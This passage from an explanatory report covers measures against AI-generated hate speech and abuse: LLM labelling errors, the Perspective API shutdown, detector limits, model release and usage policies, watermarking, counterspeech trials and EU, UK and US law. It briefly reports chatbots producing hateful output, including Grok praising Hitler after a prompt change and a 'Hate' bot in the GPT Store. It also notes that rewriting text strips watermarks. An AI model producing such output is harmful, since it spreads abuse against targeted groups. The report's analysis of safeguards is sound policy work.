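Labelling thousands of hateful texts by hand is slow and unpleasant, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. When Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label the original HateBench texts, it agreed with the human labels 86.4% of the time, compared with 88% on their own newer texts.

Most of GPT-5-mini's errors were again false alarms. It labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Its performance also varied by group, with an F1 of 0.96 for texts about Christians and about 0.76 for texts about Black people. A researcher using these labels to find which groups a model's output attacks most could mistake GPT-5-mini's errors for a pattern in that output.

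GPT-5-mini's overall F1 was 0.865, only slightly above TweetHate's 0.844, so it is best treated as another detector with its own faults. When its labels are used as the correct answers in a test, detectors that share its faults gain an advantage. This may have happened in the replication, where OpenAI's omni-moderation came first on every measure once an OpenAI model had supplied the labels. Becker and colleagues also suspect this.

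People also disagree about some labels, and a judge can't be expected to match the ones they dispute. Becker and colleagues cite research in which model labels couldn't replace human ones but still ranked other systems in much the same order as human labels did. A judge may be good enough to show that one detector is clearly better than another, but not to measure how much hate speech a model writes. To measure that, researchers also need to check a random sample of the judge's labels by hand, including those for texts it labelled harmless.

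### The end of Perspective API

Google's Perspective API, which supplied many of the toxicity scores in the research on personas and detoxification, will close after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new users in February and won't help existing users move to another tool.

The closure makes earlier results harder to check, and they were already hard to compare. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and explain that Jigsaw updated the model without letting researchers keep using an old version. When other researchers rescored *RealToxicityPrompts*, a widely used set of text openings, with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 openings changed from toxic to harmless and only 232 changed the other way. The update also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity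 benchmark. A newer language model might therefore look less toxic than an older one only because Perspective changed between the tests.

The scores are also easy to misread. Jigsaw adjusted them using a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that a post on an ordinary platform has an 80% chance of being toxic.

Another weakness is that researchers often used Perspective both to make a model less toxic and to measure the result. If Perspective wrongly classifies friendly text about gay people as toxic, a model that avoids the subject will get a better score.

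Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so future detectors can be compared with it. Perspective's replacements also have drawbacks. Detoxify is open source but was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it has some of Perspective's biases. OpenAI's detector is free, but the company can change or withdraw it, as Google did with Perspective. Becker and colleagues reduced the risk of changes by using a dated version, which other researchers can also request while OpenAI offers it.

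### Blocking, ranking or auditing?

Detectors are less suited to blocking posts than to any other task, at least on public platforms. The most successful detector in *HateDay* reached an F1 of only 0.47 at its best threshold, on tweets from India. Removing everything it flagged would delete many harmless posts and still leave many hateful ones. Platforms have private detectors and information about each user that may give better results, but they publish too little for outsiders to tell.

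A company that screens its own chatbot's replies can accept more false alarms, because the chatbot can write another reply and no user's post is removed. The company would still have to check that the filter doesn't stop the chatbot from discussing particular groups.

Detectors are more useful for ranking posts so that people can review the most suspicious ones first. Even with the imprecise detector in the example above, moderators would find one hateful post in about every 18 flagged posts, compared with one in every 100 if they read posts at random.

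How much moderators must read depends on the platform and the detector. *NaijaHate (2024)* reports that moderators could find 60% of the hateful posts on Nigerian Twitter by reviewing the top-ranked 1% of tweets, or about 9,200 a day. For most of the languages and countries in *HateDay*, reviewing 1% would find only 20% to 40%. Finding more than 80% would mean reading at least a tenth of all tweets, which for English is 5.1 million a day. A small forum could review that share, but a large platform would have to accept missing a lot of hate speech, and its moderators would also have to read a great deal of abuse.

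Auditing means using a detector to estimate how much hate speech a platform or model produces. The share of flagged texts is a poor estimate, but an auditor who knows the detector's error rates can correct it:

hateful share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the detector flags 15.7% of posts, so the formula gives (0.157 − 0.15) ÷ (0.85 − 0.15), the correct 1%. But if the auditor assumes a false-alarm rate of 14% instead of 15%, the estimate rises to 2.4%. When hate speech is rare, a small mistake about the false-alarm rate can thus shift the estimate by more than the true share of hate speech.

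Two models are harder to compare if the detector makes different kinds of mistakes on each, which may happen if one model swears more or writes more often about gay people. An auditor can test for this by having people label random samples of each model's flagged and unflagged texts. The auditor should also report the detector's version and threshold so that others can repeat the comparison.

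## What can developers, platforms and the law do outside the model?

Developers, platforms and lawmakers can slow the spread of generated abuse and make it easier to trace, but their measures mostly apply to companies. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home and delivers the output as printed leaflets avoids nearly all of these measures except criminal law.

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) list four things a propagandist needs: a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and readers who are open to it. Each is a chance to intervene, but after a workshop with 30 experts, they concluded that no single measure would be enough. The same steps largely apply to hate speech and obscene text.

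### Releasing a model

In September 2019, the software company Salesforce published every trained version of CTRL, the model that writes according to control codes. Keskar and colleagues argued that science depends on openness, and that voluntary bans by researchers have a poor record with technologies with many uses. They asked experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, to review the release beforehand. They also held an exercise to imagine ways people might misuse the model, without estimating how likely each one was.

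The model's download page included a code of conduct and asked users to report by email how they were using the model. The researchers admitted that the code had "no legal force" and hoped it would make people reflect. The code might have helped a careless developer, but a malicious one had no reason to read it or send the email. The paper came out at the same time as the model, so it gives no evidence of whether these steps worked.

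OpenAI had been more cautious with GPT-2. In February 2019 it released only a small version, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. The delay gave outsiders, including the terrorism research centre where McGuffie and Newhouse worked, time to study misuse. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, but that may be because few people wanted to misuse GPT-2. A delay also works only if other developers wait, and by November others had already released OpenGPT-2, an independent copy, and CTRL, a slightly larger model.

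Developers of open-weight models now usually publish the whole model at once, under a licence that may include rules for its use. Some test for misuse first. Before releasing GPT-OSS in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it to be harmful, but they measured its abilities in biology and hacking, not its ability to write abusive text.

Developers cannot recall a model once it is published, so the release decision is their last chance to influence every user. That decision affects all four harms: hate speech, obscene text, targeted messages and stereotypes. However, a careful release achieves little if a model that more readily produces such text is free to download.

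### Usage policies and bans

A company that hosts its own model keeps more control because it can see requests and close accounts. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid harassment, political campaigning and "demobilization", which means discouraging people from voting. The last rule would cover messages like those the Internet Research Agency aimed at Black voters in 2016, even if they were politely worded, because it depends on a message's purpose, not its wording. Usage policies do much less about stereotypes, since a charity that asks for one appeal for women and another for men breaks no rule.

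The policies also bind operators, the businesses that build products on a model and write the system prompts. Enforcement is uneven. The chatbot called "Hate" was available in OpenAI's own GPT Store, but OpenAI found and banned Russian and Iranian propagandists in 2026, even though many of their requests, such as improving an article, would have looked innocent individually. The bans don't show what share of misusers monitoring catches, and a banned user can move to another company or to an open-weight model.

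Goldstein and colleagues point out that a platform will struggle to tell whether a campaign uses a language model unless AI developers help to trace the text. The developer sees the requests and the platform sees the accounts and readers, so sharing this information could expose campaigns that neither would recognise alone. It could also invade the privacy of innocent users, as AI Dungeon did when its staff began reading players' private stories.

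#### Published system prompts

Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders check what an operator has told its chatbot to do. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after Grok's posts about "white genocide". When Grok praised Hitler that July, outsiders could read the line in its prompt about politically incorrect claims. But the published prompt didn't include the old instructions that Grok was also following.

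Publishing prompts is most useful against careless instructions, because a malicious operator can keep the prompt secret. Readers still have to predict what the instructions will do, and few would have expected a request to match the tone of a post to lead to praise for genocide. There seems to be no study of whether publishing prompts reduces harm.

### Do platforms remove generated hate speech?

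A platform can remove a hateful post without knowing whether a person or a program made it. *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), a report by CyberWell, which monitors online antisemitism, examined 307 AI-generated posts from January 2025 to February 2026. TikTok had removed 88.2% of the posts found there, Meta 67%, YouTube 28.1% and X 20%.

The overall removal rate was 63.5%, but TikTok accounted for about half of the removals. The other platforms together removed only about half of the posts they carried. The 307 posts drew more than 30 million views, about 100,000 each on average. Removal was often slow, and some posts that glorified or incited violence had hundreds of thousands or millions of views before platforms removed them.

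The posts that stayed online typically used coded language, mockery or disclaimers such as "#satire". Detectors also have trouble with politely worded hostility, so a campaign with fine control over tone might stay online longer than an openly hostile one.

These figures are a poor guide to generated text in general. CyberWell chose the posts itself, and 79.2% of them were on TikTok, Instagram or YouTube, so most were probably videos or pictures. Violent posts, which platforms remove more readily, were unusually common in the sample.

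Platform rules can cover hate speech, sexual text and some deceptive campaigns, but they don't apply to letters or to websites that welcome abuse. Companies can also relax their rules, as Meta did in January 2025 when it began to allow users to call gay people mentally ill.

Platforms can also check accounts instead of posts. Goldstein and colleagues discuss "proof of personhood", which requires evidence that a real person is behind an account. This could hinder a network of bots even if every message was polite. It would do little to stop a real person from posting generated abuse, and it might drive away a gay teenager who needs to stay anonymous.

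### How does a text watermark work?

Developers can watermark generated text so that software can recognise it later. Plain text has no place to store the signed note about origin that an image file can carry, so the watermark has to be in the choice of words.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" could come next, and a model normally picks between such words using a random number. Watermarking instead derives that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. Anyone with the key can then check whether the word choices throughout a text match it. When Google tested the technique on users of its Gemini chatbot, their ratings showed no significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked text.

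A simplified version shows why length matters. Suppose the key labels every suitable word "heads" or "tails", with new labels at each choice. Ordinary text contains 50% heads on average, and watermarked text 60%. If a text has n free choices and a share s of them are heads, its score is

z = 2√n × (s − 0.5)

which is the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average for ordinary text. Suppose heavy editing then reduces the share of heads from 60% to 55%. The table gives the approximate chance that an ordinary, unmarked text would score at least as high by luck.

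| Free choices | Watermarked text, unedited | Watermarked text, heavily edited |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Less than 1 in a billion | 0.08% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 8% |
| 50 | 8% | 24% |

A watermark is easy to detect in a long article, even after editing. It is harder to detect in a short post, because a detector that flagged the post would also flag many texts written by people. Factual passages are harder too, since they allow fewer choices of words. For example, only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia" in the title of Newton's book. Changing one word can also spoil the check on the next few, because the watermark's key uses the preceding words, and a complete rewrite removes the watermark.

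A watermark shows that a model was probably involved, but doesn't identify the user or show that the text is harmful. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person might carry the mark because Claude translated or tidied it. This could be unfair to people writing in a second language. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI had developed a text watermark but held it back partly because it could stigmatize non-native English speakers. Google was already marking text at the time.

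In an experiment with 1,601 Americans, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues found that telling participants a policy message came from an AI didn't make it significantly less persuasive (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). Watermarks may therefore be more useful to investigators tracing a campaign of long articles than to the articles' readers.

### Replying to hateful posts

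Counterspeech has changed some people's behaviour in field trials. In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) assigned 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages to receive one of three kinds of human-written reply or none. Replies that asked users to consider their targets' feelings led them to delete more of their old hateful posts (by about 0.2 standard deviations) and write slightly fewer new ones over the next four weeks (by about 0.1). Humorous replies and warnings about consequences had no consistent effect.

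Generated replies did worse in a later trial of 2,664 users of the same platform, reported in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024). A standard warning about consequences reduced the users' hate speech, but replies that a language model tailored to each post did not, and may have increased it. A reply can seem persuasive without changing the behaviour of the person who wrote the post, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*. The two field trials also found different effects for warnings, so a platform would need to test its own replies before sending thousands of them.

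Platforms can also warn users before they post. In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022), Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico report that Twitter asked users to reconsider replies that its software flagged as offensive. Users who saw these prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a control group. Such prompts may help people who write in anger and then think better of it, but they won't deter bots.

Replies to hostile messages and prompts to reconsider sending them can only address hostility that is public or on a platform that checks posts. They also don't help with stereotypes that a model adds unasked, because the sender may not notice them.

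### Which laws apply in December 2026?

European and British law now covers parts of the problem, though no law in the table is aimed specifically at stereotyped text.

| Law | Main dates | What it reaches | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | February 2, 2025 | Manipulative messages likely to cause significant harm | Ordinary persuasion and most open hatred |
| EU AI Act, marking and labelling | August 2 and December 2, 2026 | The origin of longer texts, harmful or not | Private users' labelling duties, bare models, very short texts |
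| Digital Services Act | February 17, 2024 | Illegal hate speech and sexual text on platforms, some targeted adverts | Letters, private messages, much lawful hostility |
| EU political advertising regulation | October 10, 2025 | Political adverts targeted by sensitive data | Unpaid posts |
| UK Online Safety Act | March 17 and July 25, 2025 | Illegal threats and hatred, abuse shown to children | Letters, much lawful hostility between adults |

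#### Manipulation and marking under the AI Act

The AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerability because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. Its preamble lists ethnic and religious minorities among the people whose situation can make them vulnerable. Both bans apply only if the system distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

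A chatbot built to frighten members of a religious minority out of voting might break this rule, but an advert that assumes older men like fishing would not. Regulators may find it hard to prove that a text distorted anyone's behaviour, since tailored messages have had small and uncertain effects in trials. The ban is therefore better suited to extreme cases than to everyday targeting.

Newer rules require companies that provide text generators in the EU to mark the output so that software can recognise it. They have applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Anthropic applies its marks worldwide, and OpenAI announced in October that it was extending its marking to text in the EU (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026).

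The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with the law, requires a watermark in plain text of more than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, and exempts very short text. It also lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers, because the results may be misleading. Someone who receives an abusive message may therefore have no way to check whether AI generated it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, 82 organisations had signed the part of the code for providers.

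The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who else has duties:

- Providers must make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, including bots on social networks.
- Organisations that publish generated text on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility.
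- People using AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label anything.
- Developers who release only an open-weight model, without a working system around it, don't have to build in marks, although the Commission encourages them to.

The residents' courteous letter to landlords would need no label, because private correspondence doesn't count as published. An article by a fake journalist wouldn't need one either if the newspaper's editor had properly checked it. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but when a harasser uses an open-weight model, there is no such company to fine.

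It is also unclear who is responsible when someone strips out a mark and the text spreads. The law firm Slaughter and May asks whether, for deepfakes, the platform should be liable for carrying the content or the provider for its failed marking. The marking rules are too new for good evidence of how they affect readers.

The AI Act does little about the other two harms so far. A ban on systems designed to produce non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material has applied in full since December 2, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, but it chiefly targets images. The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover software that screens job applicants, so they could help reduce biased scoring of CVs, but the law firm Cooley reports that the EU extended the deadlines for these rules in July 2026.

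#### Platforms and political adverts in the EU

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content, but it relies on other EU and national laws to determine what is illegal and doesn't define hate speech itself. EU law requires every member state to criminalise public incitement to hatred on grounds such as race and religion. It doesn't require this for sexual orientation or disability, so protection on those grounds varies between countries. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This duty could cover harmful text that is legal, but it leaves platforms much discretion.

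Evidence that the Act reduces hate speech is limited. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of adverts and restrictions on researchers' access to data. Before the Act applied, civil-society groups tested how well platforms followed a voluntary EU code on hate speech. The platforms removed 28% of the reported posts in 2016, 71% in 2020 and 64% in 2022. Public pressure can increase removals without a binding law, though the increase may not last.

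The Act also bans platforms from targeting adverts using sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Under the EU's political advertising regulation, advertisers can target online political adverts only with personal data they collected from the person, who must have explicitly consented to its use for this purpose. They can't use sensitive data for profiling, even with consent.

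Meta and Google stopped selling political adverts in the EU when the regulation took effect. This clearly shows that the regulation changed companies' behaviour, but not that voters are manipulated less. The campaigns most likely to target a minority with hostile messages may not buy adverts. The Internet Research Agency's fake activists reached many readers through ordinary posts, which the regulation doesn't cover. Honest candidates, including those from minorities, have also lost a cheap way to reach voters.

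#### Britain and the United States

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and remove it when they become aware of it. This includes threats and posts that stir up racial or religious hatred. A bot's posts count the same as posts typed by its owner. Platforms that children are likely to use must also protect them from abuse based on characteristics such as race or disability, even when that abuse is legal. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue.

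The Act's age checks for pornography don't apply to text-only material, such as written erotica. As passed in 2023, the Act also didn't clearly cover a chatbot that talks only with its user. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap.

In the United States, the First Amendment stops the government from punishing most hate speech, so the law tends to apply later, when someone acts on the hatred. The exceptions include true threats, incitement to imminent lawless action and obscenity. The state can punish someone who sends a family a real threat, whether or not a model wrote it. The residents' letter would probably be protected, but a landlord who turned a family away because of their religion would usually break the Fair Housing Act.

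The US Constitution also limits rules about political messages. In 2016, Douglass Mackey posted images that falsely told Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. One showed a Black woman, and another was in Spanish. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring against people's right to vote, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 2025 because prosecutors hadn't proved that he joined a conspiracy. Congress or a state may be able to ban lies about how to vote, but a post that merely urges Black voters to stay at home is an opinion and much harder to prohibit. In August 2025, a federal judge also struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material.

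American platforms can choose to remove hateful posts. The Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that platforms' decisions about which posts to display are protected expression. This makes it hard for a state to force them either to carry hate speech or to remove it.

### What about free expression?

Laws against hateful text can silence people who have done nothing wrong. Platforms have a reason to delete too much, because they may face a large fine for leaving up an illegal post but rarely a large penalty for deleting a lawful one. Automated filters make this worse for minorities, because they often flag harmless text about gay people. Governments may also use such powers to protect themselves. In July 2025, a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan.

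Supporters of regulation reply that hate speech also silences people, because its targets may leave a discussion to avoid abuse. They can also point out that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain removals and let users appeal. Watermarks don't remove any text, and Anthropic's watermark doesn't identify the user.

The reply is convincing for threats, lies about how to vote and networks of fake accounts, where a rule can target what someone does without judging an opinion. It is much weaker for polite hostility, because a law requiring platforms to remove it would rely on judgments that careful readers can't agree on. For a letter like the residents', it is safer to forbid the discrimination its writers ask for than to ban the letter.
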